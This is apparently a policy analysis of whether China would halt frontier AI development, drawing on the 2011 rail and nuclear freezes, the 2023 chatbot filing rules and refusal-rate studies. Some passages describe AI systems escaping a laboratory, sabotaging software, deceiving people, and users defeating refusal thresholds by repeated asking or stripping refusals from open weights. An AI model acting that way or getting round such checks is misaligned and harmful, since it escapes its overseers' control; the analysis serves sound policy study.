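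The official report, which the government had promised for September, appeared on 28 December. It blamed 54 people and found sloppy management, mishandling of the lightning strike and serious design flaws in the signalling. It considered whether hasty construction had contributed to the faults, but did not cover whether investigators had found similar problems on other lines. Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* described internet users complaining that the government was still evading responsibility.

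### What the crash did not cause

Railway construction slowed sharply in 2011, and it is tempting to credit the whole slowdown to Wenzhou. Much of it had other causes.

| Change | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of the railway minister, Liu Zhijun | February 2011 | Corruption charges |
| 300 km/h limit on the Beijing–Shanghai line | In force when the line opened in June 2011 | The new minister's safety and pricing policy |
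| Freeze on approving new lines | August 2011 | The crash |
| Lower speeds on other lines | From August 2011 | The crash, which widened an existing policy |
| Stoppages on lines already under construction | Autumn 2011 | Shortage of credit |
| Abolition of the Ministry of Railways | March 2013 | Debt and corruption as well as the crash |

Liu had driven the expansion, and the December report named him among the 54, but he had left office five months before the crash. His successor, Sheng, had announced lower speeds in the spring, so the ministry's leader already wanted a slowdown when the State Council ordered one in August.

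The ministry was also running out of money. It operated the trains and borrowed to build the lines, and by the middle of 2011 it owed more than 2 trillion yuan. Beijing was tightening credit that year to bring down inflation. By autumn the ministry could not pay many of its contractors, and work stopped on lines that the State Council had approved long before and had not ordered halted.

Total railway investment fell from about 840 billion yuan in 2010 to about 590 billion in 2011. The approval freeze can explain little of this, since it began in August and applied to projects that had not yet started. The crash may have made lenders warier, but the ministry had planned to slow down anyway. A second report in 郑州晚报 (2011) cites the ministry's plan to invest 2.8 trillion yuan between 2011 and 2015, or about 560 billion a year, compared with the more than 700 billion it spent on building lines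 in 2010.

The slowdown ended because funding returned. Late in 2011 the central government helped the ministry borrow again, and during 2012, as economic growth weakened, the ministry raised its construction budget several times. Investment was back above 800 billion yuan in 2014. By the end of 2020 China had nearly 38,000 kilometres of high-speed line, more than double the roughly 16,000 planned before the crash. Passengers made 3.855 billion rail journeys in 2023, according to 交通运输部's *2023年铁道统计公报*, the official railway statistics, compared with 1.68 billion in 2010.

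Two consequences outlasted the freeze. In March 2013 the government abolished the ministry and divided its work between a regulator and a state company that ran the trains and took over the debt, so the body that built the railways no longer supervised their safety. The 300 km/h limit lasted six years, until September 2017, when a new Chinese-designed train, the Fuxing, began running at 350 km/h on the Beijing-Shanghai line, which had opened with the lower limit.

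### A nuclear freeze after an accident abroad

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. On 16 March, at another meeting chaired by Wen, the State Council suspended approvals of nuclear power stations until officials had revised safety standards. Xinhua's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011) also reported the State Council's assurance that all operating reactors in China were safe and that the leak had not affected the country. Many people were unconvinced, and shoppers in coastal cities emptied shelves of iodised salt that week in the mistaken belief that it would protect them from radiation.

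The Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012) notes that China was the only major nuclear power to suspend approvals of new plants. Germany shut down reactors but had no new ones to approve. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China responds to Fukushima* (2012) reports that Chinese officials insisted the policy of expanding nuclear power had not changed. The tasks they set were to inspect every facility, tighten the approval process, write a nuclear safety plan and adjust the long-term targets.

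Existing projects mostly went ahead. The operating reactors kept running, and builders continued work on about 25 more. The State Council held back four approved units that were due to start construction in 2011, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. Builders started two of these in late 2012, and the other two became demonstration plants for the Hualong One, a newer Chinese design. Inspectors finished checking the operating plants in three months and those under construction by October 2011.

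The freeze nevertheless continued for another year, because the State Council had made approvals conditional on the safety plan. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China* reported the plan's preliminary approval in 2012, and the freeze ended that October, about 19 months after it began. The plan put the cost of improving 41 reactors by 2015 at 80 billion yuan ($13 billion). Any reactor built from 2016 would have to "practically eliminate" the possibility of a large release of radioactive material.

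The restart came with new conditions. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reported that Wen promised a "small number" of approvals a year. Builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. Only Generation III designs, newer reactors with a much lower calculated risk of a severe accident, would qualify. This ended approvals of the CPR-1000, a Chinese development of an older French reactor. The industry had been planning more than 50 of them, in addition to the 17 already running or under construction.

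As with the railways, some of the caution came before the accident. In January 2011, two months before Fukushima, the State Council's research office warned about the enthusiasm of provinces and companies for new plants. It wanted to limit older designs and keep the 2020 target to 70 gigawatts (GW) in operation, when some in the industry were talking of 100. It also calculated that the safety regulator would need more than four times its 1,000 staff by 2020. Fukushima helped the officials who already had these worries to prevail over the companies and provinces that wanted to build faster.

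In August 2011, Tu saw a sign that the "nuclear great leap forward" was already returning. The science ministry had just published a plan to finish a demonstration plant of a new Chinese design by 2015. He attributed the return to the lack of any effective check on the industry's influence.

### How long the nuclear slowdown lasted

The formal freeze lasted 19 months, but approvals took much longer to recover. 贾 (2026), in the China Youth Daily article *“十五五”开局 核电发展“迈大步”*, dates the real restart to 2019, after years in which approvals had slowed or stopped. Officials approved eight units in 2015 and then none for three years. Fukushima was only one reason for the slow recovery. China's first AP1000 reactors, an American design, ran years late, partly because of coolant pump problems, and electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected.

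Reactor approvals rose after 2019. The government approved four reactors in each of 2019 and 2020, five in 2021, ten in each of 2022 and 2023, 11 in 2024 and ten in 2025. The State Council approved eight more on 31 July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). That brought the total since the restart to 62, by China Youth Daily's count.

The slowdown left China with less nuclear capacity than it had planned. Before Fukushima, planners had considered as much as 80 GW by 2020, according to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*. They settled on 58 GW, but China missed both that target and its 2025 target of 70 GW. Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* attributes the shortfall partly to the disruption after Fukushima. Even so, China had 60 operating reactors in May 2026,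 according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and its target for 2030 is 110 GW.

China has never lifted its post-Fukushima halt on building inland nuclear plants. In 2011 companies were preparing to build AP1000 reactors at three sites in the Yangtze basin, Taohuajiang, Xianning and Pengze. After Fukushima, officials worried that an accident could pollute the rivers and that cooling towers would draw too much water during droughts. The 2012 restart covered only coastal sites. The inland halt looked temporary at first, because the 2014 national energy plan called for inland feasibility studies and Focus Taiwan reported in September 2015 that 31 inland sites had cleared preliminary reviews.

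No inland plant followed. 每日经济新闻's *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, says the power-system plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions only coastal bases. Another of the paper's articles, 每日经济新闻's *曾经的“核电第一省”，“加注”冲上限* (2026), surveys the country's nuclear power and covers eight provinces, all on the coast. The government kept the inland hold in place for 15 years by continuing to approve plants elsewhere, without having to declare a ban. Companies could build on the coast, where demand for electricity was also high, so the hold burdened them relatively little. The longest-lasting restrictions in the two industries, slower trains and coastal siting, still left both free to grow.

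### Comparing the two halts

The State Council responded faster to Fukushima than to the Wenzhou train crash. It froze nuclear approvals five days after the earthquake in Japan, though nobody in China had died, but took 18 days to freeze railway approvals after the crash killed 40 people. One likely reason is that the Fukushima accident did not embarrass anyone in Beijing, while halting railway approvals meant admitting that a showpiece had failed. The Ministry of Railways had built the Wenzhou line, run the trains and led the early response, which initially focused on clearing the track and reopening it.

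Fukushima also shows that China's leaders will act on a danger before it reaches the country. Chinese officials asked whether a similar combination of flooding and power loss could cause an accident at their own plants, even though the Fukushima reactors were boiling-water reactors, a type China did not operate.

The nuclear halt is better evidence of restraint for safety's sake than the railway freeze. There was no Chinese nuclear accident to cover up, and the government went on to pay for upgrades and drop a design that the industry wanted to build in large numbers. The railway freeze owed more to public anger, and a credit shortage then caused most of the slowdown. Using the fall in railway investment to measure how much growth Beijing will give up for safety would therefore lead to a large overestimate.

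The leadership did not question the technology itself in either case. Zhang Guobao, a recently retired energy official, told Scientific American that China's dependence on coal would make the nuclear suspension temporary, and the formal freeze did prove temporary. Neither halt required the government to abandon its long-term ambitions, and the rail network outgrew them.

### What carries over to frontier AI

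An order on the 2011 model would stop officials from approving new projects, let existing ones finish, send in inspectors, and resume approvals under a stricter standard. Beijing would need an approval it could withhold. A nuclear plant needs separate permits for its site, construction, fuel and operation, and the State Council approves each new project, so in March 2011 it only had to stop approving them. China has no comparable permit for training runs, and developers file their models only after training. The nearest equivalent is the NDRC's influence over data centres, but restricting those would leave developers free to train on the computers they already have.

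Sparing existing work would also soften an AI halt less than it softened the nuclear one. The CPR-1000 took more than four years to build, so a 19-month gap in approvals barely reduced the electricity supply at first. A leading AI model may be out of date within a year. If Beijing stopped frontier training for 19 months while American companies carried on, the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured would grow to about 26 months, assuming that Chinese developers learned nothing during the halt. They would learn something, but even half that increase would be a serious setback for a government that measures itself against the United States.

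Nobody had to weigh such a loss in 2011. Foreign competitors could not take over the Beijing–Shanghai line while Chinese inspectors checked its signals, or supply Guangdong's electricity in place of a delayed reactor. Yang Hao, a transport professor quoted in Wang's article, did expect the train crash to slow China's exports of rail technology, but the domestic market was large enough to sustain the industry. Both industries could resume roughly where they had stopped. An AI developer might not be able to, especially if recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, let the leading companies pull further ahead each month. The railways' quick recovery should therefore do little to reassure a leader deciding whether to pause AI.

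An AI accident might also not be visible enough to prompt a halt. At Wenzhou there was wreckage on a viaduct, and passengers and residents could post what they saw. The explosions at Fukushima were on television. An AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory, or quietly sabotaged software, might leave traces that only its developer could read, and the developer would have good reason to keep them private. If a model were used to attack a power grid, the harm would be visible, but officials might treat the attack as a crime or a foreign operation and not restrict the technology. China's internet controls are also much tighter than in 2011, so public pressure like that after Wenzhou would be harder to build.

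Fukushima is more encouraging than Wenzhou on this point, because it suggests that a sufficiently alarming accident at an American laboratory could lead Beijing to restrain Chinese developers without any Chinese victims. The comparison is imperfect, since officials had no reason to think that Japan's accident gave China a chance to overtake a rival, whereas after an American AI accident some would surely argue that China should press on and take advantage of the setback.

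The 2011 halts also had a way to end. Engineers knew why the Wenzhou signal had failed and could fix the others. Nuclear regulators had international standards to adopt, and safer reactors were already under construction in China, so stricter rules pushed the industry towards technology that the government wanted anyway. Nobody has a test that shows a powerful AI system will stay under human control. Without one, officials could not tell inspectors what to look for, or developers what to do before training could resume. A pause would then have to run indefinitely or end on a date chosen for other reasons. China's leadership has preferred short halts with clear conditions, so it would be less willing to begin such a pause.

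## Content controls and the 2023 generative AI rules

China does not require a permit to train AI models, so officials cannot withhold approval as they did for nuclear reactors in 2011. They do control public release. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has first had to show the CAC that the chatbot will stay within the Party's political limits. If meeting those limits also slows model development, Beijing already restrains frontier AI, though for reasons that have little to do with accidents or loss of control.

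### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) is an English translation. The CAC and six other bodies issued the final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Most of the changes from the draft favour developers.

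| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public only |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
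| Illegal output | Providers retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Providers stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before serving the public | Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

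The draft's accuracy requirements were its least realistic part. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no developer could guarantee true answers, nor could one vouch for every page of a training set collected from the internet. Read literally, the draft would have outlawed every chatbot, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, which had opened to invited users a month earlier. Under the final text, a provider breaks the rule by failing to take reasonable steps, whereas under the draft any false answer could have been a breach. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this change as a shift from judging outcomes to judging conduct.

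The softer penalties matter less than they seem to. The deleted fine was at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a trivial amount for a large company. The final text still refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and the CAC had used the last two to fine Didi 8 billion yuan a year earlier. Regulators can also still suspend a service, which would hurt a chatbot company far more than the fine would have.

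The most important change for frontier development is that the final rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Sun and Zeng add that an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supported internal use and supply between businesses. These rules therefore do not stop a developer from training a model of any size and using it in-house. It is unclear whether the draft would have done so. Its English translation covers research and development in its own right, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering developers only when they serve the public. The final text may have settled an ambiguity in developers' favour rather than given up a power the CAC had meant to use.

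The political clause hardly softened between the draft and the final text. Both require AI services to respect "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. The final text dropped a vague ban on content that might upset economic or social order, but added a ban on content that harms the nation's image.

### What the bargaining shows

Public comment on the draft closed on 10 May 2023, and the CAC approved the revised text internally on 23 May. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. Chinese scholars also held roundtables and published suggested amendments. Singer and Sheehan call this pushback unprecedented in Chinese AI policy.

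Developers won concessions where compliance was technically impossible or very expensive. They did not win any loosening of political control, and may not have sought it. This suggests that industry can sway a regulator when it has a practical argument and the Party's authority is not at stake. Developers could not credibly argue that a cap on training compute was impossible to meet, because they know how much compute they use and could use less. They would have to argue that a cap would let the United States pull ahead, which the leadership would find easy to accept because of its concern about the AI race.

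This episode is limited evidence of how China's leadership would respond to dangerous AI development. The draft came from one regulator, which invited comments on it. The 2021 tutoring order came from the top of the Party and the government and applied at once. If the Politburo Standing Committee decided that a training run was dangerous, it would be more likely to proceed as it did with tutoring than to publish a draft and take comments for a month.

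### How filing works

The Interim Measures leave the details of the security assessment to technical standards. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards. A national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It kept the main numbers. A developer preparing to file goes through roughly these steps:

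1. Decide whether the service needs filing. It does if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to catch most chatbots open to the general public.
2. Check the training data. The developer samples each source before and after collecting it, and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what remains. Staff check at least 4,000 items, of which 96 per cent must pass, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass.
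3. Build the test materials. These include a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out forbidden content, updated monthly. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer.
4. Test the model. Staff put at least 1,000 questions from the main bank to it, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. They then try at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.
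5. Write the report. Under the 2024 document the developer could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part.
6. File with the CAC, whose specialised teams have audited how models respond to politically sensitive questions.
7. Keep monitoring the service after launch, and repeat the assessment after every important update to the model.

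A model must answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, which is harder than blocking keywords.

A model can meet the standard even if it gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions designed to provoke them, or answers 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may accept these failures partly because a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a stray remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not threaten the Party in the way a viral post does.

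Seventeen of the 31 risks concern discrimination or prohibited content, including political content. Another 12 cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals' rights. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. None of the 31 mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, although an inspector could stretch "endangering national security" to cover some of them.

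The 2024 document did mention them. It told developers to watch for long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of this, and the main text of the 2025 standard has no equivalent passage. Instead it has more detail on matters such as hidden backdoors in models, personal information and copyright. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that the government could enforce the stricter measures in so competitive an industry. For the frontier dangers, Chinese developers have mostly relied on voluntary commitments, which 17 companies had signed by December 2024, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

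### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

The most direct measurement of political censorship comes from Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating the full set in 100 separate conversations with each model. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Asked in Chinese, the models responded as follows:

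| Model | Year tested | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60 per cent |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36 per cent |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32 per cent |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10 per cent |
| Five American models | 2023 or 2025 | 0 to 2.8 per cent |

Some of the answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

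Pan and Xu tested whether something other than censorship could explain the difference. If Chinese training data were the cause, asking the questions in English should have removed most of it, but language mattered much less than where the developer was based. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the sample released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, though its origins in a university may also explain this. The results suggest that regulation caused the difference, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that they cannot establish this with four Chinese models and no experiment.

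Other studies suggest that refusal rates are not a simple measure of censorship. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Qwen and DeepSeek refused questions about political figures most often when the prompts were in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. In some apparent refusals, the model replied that it did not know the person.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. They compared how often each model refused harmful political requests and other harmful requests of similar severity. The refusal rate for political requests, minus the rate for the others, was 18.4 percentage points higher for Chinese models than for American ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). It vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o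 and Gemini, two of the more permissive American models.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. One version concerned Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented towns. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more wary of requests to organise people, such as for a petition campaign, than of requests to express an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media likewise removed posts that could bring people together more consistently than posts that only criticised officials. But the models also refused some plain criticism, which suggests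 that developers restrict more speech than the censors do.

These studies show that content control changes the output of Chinese models, but the studies did not test whether it makes the models worse at mathematics, programming or scientific reasoning.

### Whether the controls slow frontier development

The rules delayed early chatbots. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but to everybody only at the end of August, once the rules were in force and it had approval. Officials were still writing the rules for much of those five months, though, and approvals came quickly once they took effect. Less than three weeks later, by 4 September, 11 companies reportedly had permission. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 registered services and 306 registered apps by November 2025.

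A growing list of approvals does not show how long each company waited or how many gave up. Even a short wait could matter to a developer that releases a new model every few months, because each important update requires another assessment. But the developer can keep training its next model while officials review the last one, so a delay mainly reduces sales and what the company learns from its users.

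For a text-only service, the standard requires manual checks of at least 5,600 items: 4,000 samples of training data, 1,000 test answers and 600 questions about refusal. A few dozen trained people could do this in days, though filtering an entire training set and keeping the keyword and question banks up to date would take much more work. Singer and Sheehan call the requirements highly burdensome but say that the standards gave developers a clearer way to comply. The burden is probably heaviest for small companies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, so at least some leading developers had a say in the requirements.

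Political controls could reduce a model's general ability in two ways. Filtering might remove useful text along with forbidden text, especially if a developer discards a whole website because a small share of its pages are unacceptable. Training a model to refuse or evade political questions might also make it evasive about other things, though the rule against refusing more than 5 per cent of permitted questions limits this problem. To measure either effect, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the political controls and compare the two versions on ordinary tasks. Pan and Xu, and Liu and colleagues, compared finished products, which differ in many other ways.

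Without that experiment, the gap between Chinese and American models gives a rough upper limit on the damage from censorship. The average lag of seven months that Epoch AI estimates reflects every disadvantage Chinese developers have had since 2023: scarce chips, smaller staffs, less money and political control. Chips and money would be enough to explain a lag of that size, which leaves little to attribute to censorship. DeepSeek refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions, yet its models were still among the closest to the frontier. The limit is only rough because Chinese developers catch up partly by learning from American models, which could hide some of the effect of censorship. If Washington and the American laboratories succeed in making such learning harder, any such effect would become easier to see.

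The argument that content control slows the laboratories was therefore strongest in April 2023, when the draft would have made large chatbots nearly illegal. Since July 2023 the evidence has favoured the opposing argument, that the controls do little to slow frontier development because they apply to services offered to the public. However, the requirements for training data cover pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so a company that wants to offer the same model to the public cannot wait until launch to comply. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China also issued the final version of a separate standard for these data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. According to the CAC, Baichuan stopped using questionable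 data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages during a CAC campaign that year.

Content controls therefore apply to training, but only to the choice of training data. A developer can meet every requirement and still use as much computing power as it can obtain. The 2025 standard may have loosened the limits on data. The 2024 document banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The main text of the 2025 standard has no separate ban of this kind and directs developers to use a reasonable mix of Chinese and foreign sources. The general filter for illegal content remains, so the practical difference could be small.

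### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

Rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, extending the state's controls from the content chatbots produce to how they interact with people. Shortly beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents that imitate people. The 2023 measures had already required providers to keep children from becoming dependent on or addicted to generative AI.

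The companies' response resembles Tencent's in 2021, when it tightened its limits on young players before the regulator acted. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest AI developers, gave up agents they had already released, which is a real restriction. But the restriction applies to the service, so the companies could keep improving the models that powered the agents, and any engineers who had worked on the agents would be free for other projects. Leaders who wanted to show they can discipline the AI industry could issue many rules like this without slowing frontier training.

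### Whether the filing system could serve safety

The CAC has built its system in stages. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created a registry that officials later adapted for generative AI, and Singer and Sheehan write that this work taught regulators what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. Few governments have as much experience requiring AI developers to seek approval. Chinese officials now test models before release, companies are used to preparing for the tests, and managers sign their names to the results.

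The Interim Measures also require developers to explain the sources and types of their training data and how their algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical support and data on request. Sun and Zeng consider this provision stricter than the draft version, which required only descriptions. An inspector looking for dangerous capabilities would need this kind of access, although nothing indicates that the CAC has used it for that purpose.

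Developers already have to update their test banks every month, so they could easily add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks, but turning the filing system into a safety test would be much harder. The current test measures what a model says in response to questions, and it allows for occasional mistakes. A model that explained how to make a dangerous virus in one of every 20 attempts would meet the 95 per cent refusal target, but its refusals would not stop a determined user, who could ask 20 times. Safety testers also need to find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to bypass its refusals or removes them, as users of an open-weight model can do on their own computers.

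Timing is the larger obstacle. The assessment comes only after training, and a system could escape human control while still inside the company, where the research exemption applies. For filing to help against that danger, Beijing would have to require assessments before or during training and extend them to models that the public never sees. Officials could write such a rule without a new agency and enforce it through data centres and the developers' existing contacts with the CAC. But the rule would reverse the research exemption, the concession that matters most to frontier developers. They have relied on it since July 2023 and would probably fight the change harder than they fought the original draft.

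## The 2024 call for AI safety oversight and what followed

In July 2024, the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee adopted a 60-item reform programme, and one sentence in it told officials to create a system for supervising AI safety. Such a system could go further than the CAC's filing system, which tests what a chatbot tells the public. In the roughly two years since, Chinese officials, scholars and companies have produced an association, a set of company promises, three versions of a governance framework and plans for a benchmark. None of these could stop a training run. A national AI law might, but China has not yet passed one.

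### One sentence in a reform programme

The sentence reads 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English translation contains a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", after a clause about strengthening cybersecurity. The sentence is in item 51, on public safety, in the decision's national security section. The same item covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicine, and biosecurity.

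That placement helps clarify *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The decision deals with generative AI separately in item 40, on governing the internet, which also covers online news and public opinion. If the drafters had only wanted tighter control over what chatbots say, they could have stopped at item 40. By putting AI next to epidemics and industrial accidents, they also treated it as a source of physical harm. But the sentence also ties AI to cybersecurity, so they may have been thinking more of hackers than of systems that escape human control.

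In August 2024, The Economist asked whether Xi was an AI doomer, noting the other risks that AI had been grouped with. It also quoted a study guide telling Party officials to give up unrestrained growth that came at the expense of safety. According to Elmgren and colleagues, many observers expected a Chinese version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up to test frontier models. The Chinese wording did not promise one, since *jianguan* means supervision and regulation, and *zhidu* means a system of rules, which existing ministries could run without a new agency.

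The decision also gave officials until 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, to complete all its reforms, so the lack of a finished system in 2026 does not mean that they have dropped the idea.

### What Xi has said since

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, held one of its regular study sessions, at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. The topic was AI. Xi spent much of his speech on self-reliance in chips and software and on putting AI to use, but he also said that AI brought risks China had never faced before. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would stay "safe, reliable and controllable". This was more specific than the plenum's sentence. Officials who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would first have to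 know about it, and monitoring and early warning are how they would find out.

Xi's warnings grew stronger in 2026. In January he warned another Politburo study session about losing control of future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong.

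Nine days later, Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He presented four views on AI that paired openness with controllability, and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, this was the first known time he had applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI in particular.

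Much depends on what Xi meant by "control". Chinese policy documents have long said AI should be *kekong*, or controllable, and the DigiChina commentary points out that officials have used this word for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. In Shanghai Xi also used *shikong*, "loss of control", which the commentary interprets as AI systems misbehaving. Matt Sheehan reads Xi's "control" more broadly.

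The two readings lead to different policies. Officials could meet a broad demand for control by using Chinese chips, keeping foreign software out of power stations and making sure that the Party can switch off a service, all while developers trained ever larger models. If Xi meant that a model might resist its own operators, the existing controls do little to address the problem, because the filing standard does not test for it. Even the DigiChina commentary, which favours the narrower reading of *shikong*, casts doubt on whether the speech shows concern about alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

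Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi's Shanghai speech was about global governance and that he used it to announce cooperation with several international bodies. A warning about runaway AI in that setting suits a leader who wants other governments to see China as the responsible power. The January study session and the July meeting with scientists had no foreign audience, so they are better evidence that he is worried. However, neither led to any published limit on developers.

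### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the closest thing to a Chinese AI safety institute, launched in Paris in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit. It describes itself to foreigners as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but its Chinese name uses the word "network", which is more accurate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) bases its account of the association on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

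Its members already existed:

- Tsinghua University, which provides the address, the phone number and many of the leading figures.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two state-backed research centres.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI systems.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under that ministry, which had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to speak for industrial development and balance the safety researchers.

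The leaders have good access to people in power. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Several have worried publicly about catastrophic risks for years. The founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is stronger language than anything in the Third Plenum decision.

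But the association's main task is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. It also advises the government but does not test models itself. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to Elmgren and colleagues. An NDRC official had confirmed that the government backed it, though the exact relationship remained unclear.

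Some of its members do work on frontier risks that it does not do itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, published a framework for managing these risks, along with an analysis of the risks posed by various Chinese and foreign models. They covered risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, such as models that deceive people or carry out research on their own, and they used testing software written by the British institute. If the leadership wanted to know which models were dangerous, it could ask these researchers. They can publish results, but they have no authority to make a company act on them.

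The June 2025 paper expressed cautious optimism because a recent speech by Xi suggested that the association's founders might be influencing the leadership. It named the Shanghai conference that July as an early test of that influence. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese and foreign experts held panels on safety, but no binding limits on frontier developers followed.

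### Promises by the companies

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the signing. The companies promised to test their own models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about what the models can do, to set up internal safety teams and to take precautions with open-source releases.

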